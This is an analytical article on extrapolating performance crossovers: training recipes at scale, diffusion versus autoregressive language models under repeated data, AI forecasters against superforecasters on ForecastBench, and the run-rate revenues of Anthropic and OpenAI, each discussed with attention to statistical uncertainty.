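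Lourie and colleagues limit their advice to comparisons that use the same training data. Models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when their loss is equal, so loss is a reasonable basis for choosing between models. This relationship doesn't hold when the dataset changes, which is one reason Magnusson and colleagues had to use noisy benchmark scores.

### An advantage tested at eight times the fitted compute

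The model-growth study provides some of the best evidence for extrapolation. Its most successful recipe begins training with a shallower model, copies some of the layers partway through, and trains the copies separately. This saves compute early in training, when extra layers are less useful. The researchers tuned the new recipe and a standard transformer separately and fitted a curve to each over budgets from about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. On a dataset of educational web pages, the loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.1146 for the new recipe and 0.1095 for the standard one.

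They then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the most compute used for any model in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. It scored 0.387 on CORE, a collection of 22 benchmarks, compared with a separate forecast of 0.384. The fitted curves give the new recipe a 1.8-fold compute advantage at this scale, rising to the projected 2.7-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

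The test supports the new recipe's curve more than the comparison with the standard recipe. The researchers did not train a standard transformer at the same scale, so the 1.8-fold advantage still relies on an extrapolated curve for the standard recipe. They also assumed that both curves have the same floor. If that floor is too high, both recipes would do better than predicted at large scales, and the new recipe's unexpectedly low loss would be little evidence about its lead. The projection to 10²⁵ FLOP is for about 8,000 times as much compute as the test used.

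Even so, the projected lead is fairly robust to errors in the slopes. In the study's main experiments, each slope had a standard error below 0.001. If the slope errors here were independent, with standard errors of 0.001, the slope difference of 0.0051 would have a standard error of 0.0014. With the advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP held at 1.6-fold, changing the slope difference by two standard errors either way gives a 2.0- to 3.5-fold advantage at 10²⁵. For the standard recipe to catch up by then, the slope difference would have to be about −0.0047, seven standard errors from the estimate. This calculation assumes that both recipes have the same floor. If the new recipe had a higher floor, the standard one would eventually overtake it.

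Careless tuning could have hidden the growing advantage. Using the standard transformer's settings for a related design in the same study raised a small model's loss by only 0.008. But with those settings, the design's advantage stayed constant as models grew, whereas it had increased with the design's own settings.

### Choosing a side of the crossover

A developer choosing a recipe for one planned run only needs to know which curve is lower at that amount of compute, which is often much easier to determine than where the curves cross. In the example from the earlier sections, the 95% interval for the crossover runs from 790 to 28 million times the central compute. But at 100 times the central compute, the present leader is ahead by 0.027 in log loss, with a standard error of 0.007, so it is clearly the better choice if the fitted lines hold that far.

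We can judge Xiao's prediction in the same way. The table compares the choice a developer would have made from the fitted curves with the choice they would have made by ranking the two recipes at 40 exaFLOPs.

| Planned run (exaFLOPs) | Better recipe | Choice by ranking | Choice by fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| 300 to 4,000 | Red | Blue | Blue |
| Above 5,000 | Red, if it stays ahead | Blue | Red |

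The fitted curves were wrong about the crossover by a factor of at least 13, but they never led to a worse choice than ranking the recipes did. They would have misled only someone planning a run between the real and predicted crossovers. But that range includes everything from about 8 to 100 times the largest fitted run, where a developer would be most likely to use the prediction.

Choosing the wrong recipe matters little near the crossover, because the losses there are almost equal. But in the running example, the losses differ by 1% at ten times the crossover compute, and making up that difference would take almost 30% more compute, which is a substantial amount for an expensive run.

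The position of the crossover matters more to someone deciding whether to keep working on a recipe that is currently behind. Xiao warns that developers who judge ideas only by small experiments will promote some that stop working at scale and abandon others that would have become useful. The paper recommends testing promising recipes at progressively larger scales until their curves cross or the developer is confident enough to commit.

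Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, made this approach a standard procedure for comparing model designs. Researchers fit curves to runs of two designs at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. They then train both designs at a billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens, using roughly nine times the compute of the largest fitted budget. For the two reference designs, the fitted curves predicted the loss of larger runs to within about 0.33%. The procedure compares only finished runs because, as Wen and colleagues also found, the designs' ranking can reverse late in training as the learning rate falls.

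## Diffusion and autoregressive language models when data is limited

When developers train language models repeatedly on a small collection of text, diffusion models at first perform worse than the usual autoregressive models but later overtake them. Two teams observed this crossover in 2025, and one published a formula for the compute at which it happens. In later experiments, most or all of the diffusion models' lead disappeared when researchers did more to stop the autoregressive models from memorising the training data.

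### Why repetition helps diffusion models for longer

An autoregressive model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model, the kind used in these studies, trains on texts with a random share of their tokens hidden and learns to predict those tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To write text, it starts with every position hidden and fills the positions in over several steps, in any order.

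Diffusion models learn inefficiently from fresh text because they have to learn many prediction orders instead of one and get feedback only on the hidden tokens. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model on text they did not repeat. A diffusion model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP needed 17.8 times as much compute as an autoregressive model with the same loss.

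When training data is repeated, an autoregressive model gets the same prediction tasks on every pass and eventually memorises the answers, while a diffusion model gets a new set of masked tokens to fill in each time. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, point out that a text of L tokens has 2^L possible masking patterns but only L prefixes to continue from, although a model learns nearly the same thing from many of the patterns. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a small matched comparison, found that the autoregressive model learned faster but overfitted earlier, as expected.

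### The critical-compute formula

For *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, with up to 800 passes over the data. The models had 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Both kinds used the same architecture and training settings, except where their training objectives required differences.

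They then fitted a law for repeated data that Muennighoff and colleagues had developed for autoregressive models. It assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. For E passes over U unique tokens, this is approximately

D′ = U + U·R·(1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

where a larger R means that repeated text keeps its value for longer. The law puts D′ in the Chinchilla formula in place of the number of tokens, and adjusts the number of parameters in a similar way. The fitted R was about 494 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive ones. With these constants, 100 passes are worth about 91 passes' worth of fresh text to a diffusion model, but only 31 to an autoregressive one.

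The critical compute follows in three steps. First, one uses each fitted law to calculate the loss for a given compute C and a given number of unique tokens U, after choosing how to divide the compute between model size and passes. Second, one finds the C at which the two losses are equal. Third, one repeats this for different values of U and fits a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes. Prabhudesai and colleagues' line is

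log₁₀ U = 0.460 log₁₀ C − 1.050

and solving for C gives

log₁₀ C = (log₁₀ U + 1.050)/0.460, or C ≈ 192 · U^2.174

with C in FLOP. Prabhudesai and colleagues call this a closed-form expression, but the exponent comes from a fitted line and not from algebra. A value near 2 is plausible, because compute is proportional to parameters times unique tokens times passes. If the best model size grew in proportion to the unique data, and the crossover always came after the same number of passes, the critical compute would grow as U². With the fitted exponent, ten times the data raises it about 150-fold.

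| Unique tokens | Critical compute from the formula (FLOP) | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | Observed |
| 50 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | Observed |
| 100 million | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ | Observed |
| 500 million | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Extrapolated, with one diffusion run nearby |
| 1 billion | 7.0 × 10²¹ | Extrapolated |
| 10 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Extrapolated |

The observed crossovers lie close to the line, but they cover only a fourfold range of unique data. To check the extrapolation, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 2.3 billion parameters for 130 passes over 500 million tokens. They stopped the run after it had used a little over half the critical compute, assuming six FLOP per parameter per token. The model still beat their best autoregressive model on seven of nine benchmarks. This supports a diffusion lead at five times the largest amount of data in the fit,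 but a single run can't show where the lead began, and the formula predicts loss rather than benchmark scores.

The autoregressive law fits less well than the diffusion law, explaining 76% of the variance in the losses compared with 98%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) points out that the autoregressive law assumes more passes over the data never raise the loss, whereas autoregressive models with standard settings get worse after too many passes.

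The crossover depends even more on the loss at which the autoregressive curve levels off. With 100 million unique tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes, using 29 times as much compute. By then the autoregressive models had stopped improving, so the crossover was the point where the diffusion curve fell to their best loss. If better settings had lowered that loss by 4.3%, to 3.55, the curves would not have crossed within the experiment.

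### Crossovers in larger models

Ni and colleagues found crossovers at a larger scale when they trained diffusion and autoregressive models with 1 to 8 billion parameters for 96 passes over a billion tokens. Diffusion models overtook autoregressive models of the same size, and the crossover came earlier in training for larger models. Autoregressive models performed worse as model size increased from 1 to 8 billion parameters, while diffusion models kept improving. The smallest diffusion model finished ahead of every autoregressive model.

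A crossover that comes earlier in training can still take more compute if the model is larger. An 8-billion-parameter model uses eight times as much compute per token as a 1-billion-parameter model, so it would have to cross in less than an eighth of the tokens to use less compute.

In another experiment, Ni and colleagues kept the model size at 1 billion parameters and the training length at 96 billion tokens, and varied the amount of unique text. The crossover came later as unique text increased, and above about 1.5 billion unique tokens it did not appear before training ended. Better-quality text also delayed the crossover slightly. They estimate that diffusion models get more than three times as much out of each unique token, because one trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion.

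The timing of the crossover also depended on the benchmark. Ni and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code. The diffusion model took the lead early on one pair of programming benchmarks, but only near the end of training on another. Loss and accuracy can also move in different directions, since the autoregressive models often kept improving on benchmarks after their validation loss had started to rise.

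All these crossovers came at less compute than the formula predicts. The smallest models trained on a billion unique tokens used about 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, a twelfth of the formula's value, and the code models used about a seventieth. But Ni and colleagues compared models of equal size, mainly on benchmarks, while the formula compares the best loss each kind can reach with a given amount of compute. A developer using the formula could choose a smaller autoregressive model or stop its training earlier, which would delay the crossover. The two studies also used different text. Both found that more unique data delays the crossover, but because of these differences, Ni and colleagues' results can't confirm or refute the formula's exponent of 2.174.

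### Stronger autoregressive baselines

Both teams thought their settings might favour the autoregressive models, because developers had originally tuned such settings for them. But that tuning was mostly for training runs that use each text once, where memorisation is less of a problem. A model trained on the same text many times needs more regularisation, which means methods that discourage memorising, such as weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that both studies used a weight decay of 0.1.

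Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay for their largest autoregressive models was about 30 times the standard value. They trained on 200 million unique tokens and tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes over the data together for each model size. The best loss with standard weight decay was 3.75. With tuned weight decay, loss kept falling as models grew, towards a fitted floor of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the estimated floor to 3.17.

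Those floors are extrapolations to infinitely large models, and in the second case to infinitely many of them, but the models Kim and colleagues actually trained also did much better than the baseline. The standard recipe would have needed 2.09 times as much unique data to match their best single model, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five models. The 3.75 figure is similar to Ni and colleagues' estimate for diffusion, although the baselines and datasets differ. Kim and colleagues trained no diffusion models, so their results show only that the usual autoregressive baseline was weak.

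Xu and colleagues made the direct comparison, using 100 million unique tokens of web text. The table gives their validation losses.

| Model and weight decay | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, standard | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, standard | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, strong | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

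The first two rows reproduce the diffusion lead. Stronger regularisation then lowered the autoregressive loss by about 12% at every size. A reduction just over a third as large would have removed the crossover from Prabhudesai and colleagues' runs at 100 million tokens. The stronger regularisation also helped the diffusion models, but not enough to keep them ahead. The tuned autoregressive models needed only 16 or 32 passes over the data, while Xu and colleagues trained the diffusion models for 500 or 800. They conclude that weak regularisation of the autoregressive models explains most of the previously reported gap.

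An observed crossover can therefore be repeatable and still mislead a developer choosing between the two kinds of model. The experiments measured where diffusion models overtake autoregressive models trained with a weight decay of 0.1. A developer with limited data would want to know where diffusion models overtake the best available autoregressive model, and repeating the original runs wouldn't show that.

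In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal on benchmarks. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. The plain autoregressive model averaged 46.8% and the diffusion model averaged 48.1%. Raising the autoregressive model's weight decay to 0.5 increased its score to 50.0%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal signals during training, increased it to 51.3%. An autoregressive model trained with randomly hidden input tokens scored 48.0%, almost the same as the diffusion model, so hiding tokens probably accounts for most of diffusion's advantage.

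The original teams had also tried such remedies, with less success. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no improvement from dropping at least a quarter of the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, but training on 16 different token orders brought their autoregressive model close to diffusion. Gao and colleagues also found that dropout on attention weights did little for benchmark scores, and got their best result by applying it in a different part of the network. Ni and colleagues found that dropout and hiding input tokens both helped but left a clear gap with diffusion. Their models had only one unique token per parameter, compared with five in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so overfitting may have been harder to prevent.

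Changing the training examples can also lower the loss. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an autoregressive model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens, and its loss was lowest after 16 passes over the data. Replacing some tokens at random, reversing some texts, and sometimes training the model to predict a token further ahead than the next one lowered the best loss by 5%, from 4.015 to 3.805. They did not train a diffusion model for comparison.

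### A possible crossover between tuned models

In Xu and colleagues' results, the tuned autoregressive models' lead shrinks from 0.11 at 140 million parameters to 0.06 at 257 million and 0.02 at 664 million. A straight line through these gaps against the logarithm of model size reaches zero at about 900 million parameters. Three points can't establish a crossover there, since the gap could also level off just above zero. The diffusion baseline may also be the weak one this time, because Xu and colleagues searched for the best settings for the autoregressive models but only copied the resulting weight decay to the diffusion models. However, training the autoregressive models partly on masked text lowered their loss further and increased their lead at 664 million parameters to 0.06.

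Whether diffusion or autoregressive models come out ahead could depend on how researchers score diffusion models. An autoregressive model's loss is exact, but the usual figure for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its loss, averaged over random orders of filling in the text. Wang and colleagues calculated the exact loss for the order a model uses when it generates text. For the same trained models, this reduced diffusion's compute disadvantage on fresh text from 17.8-fold to 12.8-fold, equivalent to about 2% in loss. If the same correction applied to Xu and colleagues' tuned models, diffusion would be ahead at 664 million parameters, about level at 257 million and still behind at 140 million.

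Changing how diffusion models are scored can move an extrapolated crossover by many orders of magnitude. Wang and colleagues estimate diffusion's compute disadvantage only within their measured range, because a little noise in the exponents would greatly change an extrapolated figure. Their fitted exponents are 0.0618 for autoregressive models and, for diffusion, 0.0623 with the upper bound and 0.0659 with the exact loss. If extended, the lines for fresh text would cross at more than 10¹⁰⁰ FLOP with the upper bound and around 10³⁷ FLOP with the exact loss, but neither number has any practical meaning.

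When training data is repeated, the crossover is close enough to test. None of these follow-up studies compares strongly regularised diffusion and autoregressive models at 1 to 8 billion parameters, the range in which Ni and colleagues found that the largest diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones. The crossovers at that scale might therefore still occur with better tuning.

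## AI systems and human superforecasters

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) projected that AI would match the best human forecasters in November 2026. The projection was made for the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems and people on questions about future events. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity. The projected date was close, four months after the announcement, and the outcome fell inside the 95% interval. But "parity" meant only that a statistical test had found no difference, and the human scores in the comparison were two years old.

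Because the human score stays fixed, this crossover has only one moving curve and doesn't depend on a small difference between two slopes.

### How ForecastBench scores forecasters

Superforecasters are people with a consistently accurate record in forecasting tournaments. For its original benchmark, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) recruited 39 of them for nine days. Each received 20 random questions from a set of 200. After about half that time, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer further questions. Each question got eight forecasts on average, and the median was the group's answer.

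The benchmark uses the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The superforecasters averaged 0.096 in 2024. The general public scored 0.121, and the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

ForecastBench has two types of question. A program generates dataset questions from statistical series. One example is whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and cover events such as a military clash between India and Pakistan. The overall score is the average of the scores on the two types.

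Newer models answer newer questions, which may be easier or harder than those of 2024, so the institute now adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market gave 70% to an event that happened, the price's squared error was 0.09, and a forecaster who said 80% gets 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every question and the accuracy of every forecaster together. Two forecasters who never answered the same question can then be compared through others who shared questions with both. The superforecasters and GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, had no questions in common, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between them is entirely extrapolated.

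### Four projected dates

In 2024, Karger and colleagues extrapolated a crossover from training compute by fitting a straight line to the models' Brier scores against the logarithm of compute. The line reached the superforecasters' score at 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a bootstrapped 95% interval from 9.7 × 10²⁵ to 8.7 × 10²⁸. The upper limit is about 130 times the central estimate, and the lower limit is about a seventh of it. The slope was barely significant (p = 0.046), so a 95% interval from Fieller's method would only just be finite.

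The October 2025 projection used time as the input. The best models had improved by about 0.016 Brier points a year. After the difficulty adjustment, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, so the gap was a little over a year of progress. The institute published two updates before the outcome. In January 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) kept the central date. In March, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) moved it later.

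| Projection | Overall parity (95% interval) | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | June 2026 | March 2026 |
| January 2026 | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| March 2026, Brier score | March 2027 (February 2026 to January 2028) | not given | not given |
| March 2026, Brier Index | May 2027 (April 2026 to May 2028) | not given | not given |
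| Outcome | Likely parity announced July 2026 | May 2026 | First AI lead, 29 June 2026 |

The last projection uses a new scale, the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. The new scale keeps the ranking the same but changes the shape of the trend, which moved the projected date by two months. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence that progress was more linear on either scale.

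In October and January, the overall date was later than the dates for both question types, probably because each line follows the record-holders for its own type of question. If all three lines followed the same models, the overall date would fall between the other two, because the overall score is an average. But in October, OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions. AI can therefore match people on each type of question before any one system matches them overall.

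The intervals come from fitting a linear trend to a few record-setting models over about two years. Kučinskas and colleagues explain that the intervals reflect uncertainty in the fit, not uncertainty about whether progress will stay linear. By that description, the intervals also leave out error in the human score.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the leaderboard, found that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. On those questions, the superforecasters beat the market price by 0.0173 Brier points, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Market questions make up half of the overall score, so this uncertainty could shift that score by about 0.0085 points either way. At 0.016 points a year, that would move the parity date by six months in either direction, before counting any error from the dataset questions.

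### The date and the interval

The announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, came four months before the date projected in October and January, and eight to ten months before the dates projected in March. But its standard for parity was easier to meet than the projections' standard, because a system can be statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters while it is still slightly worse. The fitted lines cross only when the scores are equal.

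According to Lightning Rod, a company with its own system on the leaderboard, the superforecasters still ranked first overall on 6 July, with a Brier Index of 69.3. Several AI systems scored within the superforecasters' confidence interval. The predicted crossover had therefore not quite happened, and a date in late 2026 may have been about right.

The easier standard can bring the date forward by months. Dominus's interval implies that market questions alone contribute a standard error of about 0.0043 to the overall human score. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, a system could be 0.007 points behind and still pass. That is about five months of progress at the October rate, and noise in the other scores would increase the difference.

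The projection for dataset questions was the most accurate. The institute projected June 2026 twice, and it says AI systems matched the superforecasters in May. For market questions, AI systems first took the lead three months after the date projected in October and about a month before the date projected in January. The original 95% interval for market questions ran from March 2025 to December 2028. It began seven months before the projection was published, even though the superforecasters were still ahead at publication.

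All four overall intervals contain July 2026, but they rest on many of the same models, so together they are little more evidence than one success would be. They were also about two years wide, though still narrow enough to distinguish between the two predictions that Bastani and colleagues started with. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Both the projection and the outcome were closer to Cowen's prediction.

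The trend also did better than a survey that the institute published in February 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Beating the superforecasters is a higher standard than parity, but the July scores were already close.

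### No significant difference is not equality

The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a human lead at least this large 14% of the time. That's too often to rule out equal accuracy, but a real human advantage could give the same result. With few enough questions, the test would fail to distinguish even a much worse system from the superforecasters.

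Overlapping confidence intervals don't establish equality either. The institute notes that many of the systems' intervals overlap substantially, and calls the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. In the 2024 data, the intervals for superforecasters (0.076 to 0.116) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.099 to 0.146) also overlapped, but the difference was significant (p < 0.001). Both had answered the same questions, so much of the chance variation in their scores was shared and cancelled out in the comparison. In 2026, superforecasters and AI systems had no questions in common, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

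To show that two forecasters are about equally good, researchers would have to choose the largest difference they consider unimportant, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. The results on market questions are far from meeting this standard. Dominus found that Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.0220 points, while the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173. Cassi's lead is 0.0047 points, and the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012. The 95% interval therefore runs from Cassi being 0.020 points behind to 0.029 ahead. At the October rate for market questions, 0.015 points a year, that range is equivalent to being between 16 months behind and almost two years ahead.

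With so much noise, the order can reverse several times around a crossover. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026, Good Judgment describes an earlier case on the preliminary leaderboard, which ranks new entrants on dataset questions alone. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but three had fallen below them by April as more questions resolved. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, and this result is harder to attribute to chance.

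### Models, tools and the best of many

The October trend came from models that the institute itself had prompted, without access to news. Bastani and colleagues expected systems with better prompting, further training or live information to forecast more accurately. The institute opened the leaderboard to such systems at the same time, and they soon took the top places among AI entries. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for current information, and combines the forecasts of several models. In January, xAI's entry averaged eight forecasts from a Grok model with access to web search.

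Adding tools can produce a one-off improvement that a trend in the underlying models wouldn't predict. The January and March projections included some systems with tools, but the October one did not. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems and would match top humans by the end of the year. If so, the October projection was nearly right for the kind of model it was based on, and specialised systems matched top humans earlier than it projected.

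The leading system's score probably includes some luck, because it is the best of many. If ten equally good systems had independent errors with a standard error of 0.005 points, the best of them would look, on average, 0.008 points better than it was, which is equal to half a year of progress. The real bias is probably smaller, since systems that answer the same questions share much of their luck. The trend has some of the same bias because it is fitted to record-holders, but the bias grows as more systems enter. One respondent in the institute's survey predicted that some system would eventually beat the human score by chance.

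Dominus tried to account for this by testing 527 entries against the market price they had been shown. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers the uncorrected tests fair because other people had singled out these two beforehand. This isn't fully convincing for Cassi's system, because the institute had singled it out for leading the same leaderboard, on much of the same data.

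The comparison favours people in one respect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post objected that it compared a single model with the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than the group's individual members. This objection applies less to the 2026 leaders, which also combine several forecasts.

### How much comes from the market price

The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like forecasting than dataset questions, because market questions often require judgement about unusual events. But the tournament leaderboard's standard prompts include a recent market price, so a model can score well by repeating it. On 122 market questions, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 forecasts were identical to the price given.

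After the July announcement, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that nobody had examined whether the leading systems were doing the same. Dominus's analysis, published four weeks later, gives a partial answer. In August 2026, a forecaster who repeated the price in the prompt would have had a Brier Index of 70.9 on market questions, or 72.3 by repeating the more recent price from the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so copying either price doesn't explain Cassi's score. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

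Much of the models' performance on these questions still comes from the market price. The institute runs its own models with and without the price, and their median index was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. A crossover on market questions therefore compares how much people and AI systems can add to a price, and is weak evidence of how well either would do on a question with no market.

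Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, though it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

### The human score from 2024

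Good Judgment mainly objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with a human score from July 2024. It adds that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives, while ForecastBench recorded people working largely alone. The original study did include a group stage, but it had only eight forecasts per question, whereas Good Judgment says it normally assigns at least 16 people.

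Good Judgment also points out that AI developers now know the format and sources of the dataset questions, and can prepare for them as the superforecasters could not. The institute accepts part of the wider objection, and warned in its July announcement that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time and that the results may shift as more questions resolve.

If the superforecasters have improved since 2024, perhaps by using AI themselves, the crossover again depends on the difference between two slopes. Suppose they improved by 0.004 points a year, a quarter of the AI rate. In July 2026 they would be 0.008 points ahead of any system that had just matched their 2024 score. The gap would close at 0.012 points a year, so AI would reach parity with current superforecasters eight months later. Nobody has measured their actual rate of improvement on these questions.

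The superforecasters' published 2024 index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their lead over the market price had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to a constant that the institute adds to every adjusted score. The constant reflects the average difficulty of all the resolved questions, and it had risen by 37%. Comparing Cassi's August score of 76.6 with the human score from April would therefore wrongly put the superforecasters ahead.

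Metaculus, a forecasting platform, keeps its human baseline current by recruiting a team of professional forecasters each season to compete with AI systems on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that the ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals did better than every individual bot.

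| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These results support the claim that AI systems are now close to skilled human forecasters, and they don't depend on a score from 2024. They also show that a short trend can be badly misleading. A straight line through the first four seasons falls by 3.5 points a quarter. Anyone who extended it in mid-2025 would have predicted that the bots would never catch up, but a year later they almost had.

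The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. If the superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions, their scores can be compared directly, and much of the luck will cancel out, as it did in 2024. Good Judgment has already objected that another one-off round would also go out of date, and would prefer a continuing competition in which people and AI systems can update their forecasts.

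## The revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI

In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI projected that Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's in August of that year, when both would be earning about $43 billion a year. Anthropic overtook OpenAI around the end of March, at about $25 billion a year. That date was within Epoch AI's 90% interval, but neither company was on its fitted line at the crossover.

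### Annualized revenue and the projection

Annualized revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to the technology news site The Information, it is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic instead multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). A fast-growing company's run rate is far above its revenue for the past year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, while its revenue for that year was $4.6 billion.

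Epoch AI collected run rates from company statements and press reports, starting when each company first reported $1 billion. Anthropic's had grown about 10-fold a year (90% interval 8 to 12) and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold (3.3 to 3.6). Exponential curves fitted to these run rates explained 98% of the variance for Anthropic and 99% for OpenAI. The 90% interval for the crossover ran from February 2026 to April 2027.

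This case was favourable compared with the earlier examples. On a logarithmic scale, the slopes differed by more than eight standard errors, compared with 2.5 for the Olympic sprinters. The predicted crossover was also less than a year away.

Epoch AI warned that the interval reflected only noise in the data and that growth this fast often slows. There was already weak evidence of a slowdown, because a curve with a break in July 2025 fitted Anthropic's history somewhat better than a single exponential, and that curve rose only 7-fold a year after the break. That rate would delay the crossover to December 2026. Both companies also expected slower growth in 2026. OpenAI reportedly budgeted for about 2.2-fold growth and Anthropic for 4-fold at most.

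### How long the wait should be

If OpenAI's run rate is R times Anthropic's, and the two grow by factors of g_O and g_A a year, they are equal after

t = ln R / ln(g_A/g_O)

years. This is d/g again, with the gap and the slope difference both in natural logarithms.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, puts the two companies' combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026. Anthropic's share was $9 billion, which leaves $21 billion for OpenAI, so R, the ratio of OpenAI's run rate to Anthropic's, is 2.33 and ln R is 0.847.

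| Anthropic's growth | OpenAI's growth | ln(g_A/g_O) | Wait from 1 January 2026 | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.4-fold | 1.079 | 9.4 months | October 2026 |
| 7-fold | 3.4-fold | 0.722 | 14.1 months | March 2027 |
| 4-fold | 2.2-fold | 0.598 | 17.0 months | June 2027 |

Lowering Anthropic's annual growth factor from 10 to 7 lengthens the wait for the crossover by 49% (1.079/0.722 − 1), whatever the starting values. The companies' own plans involve much slower growth but delay the crossover by only three more months, because both companies slow down and the effects partly cancel.

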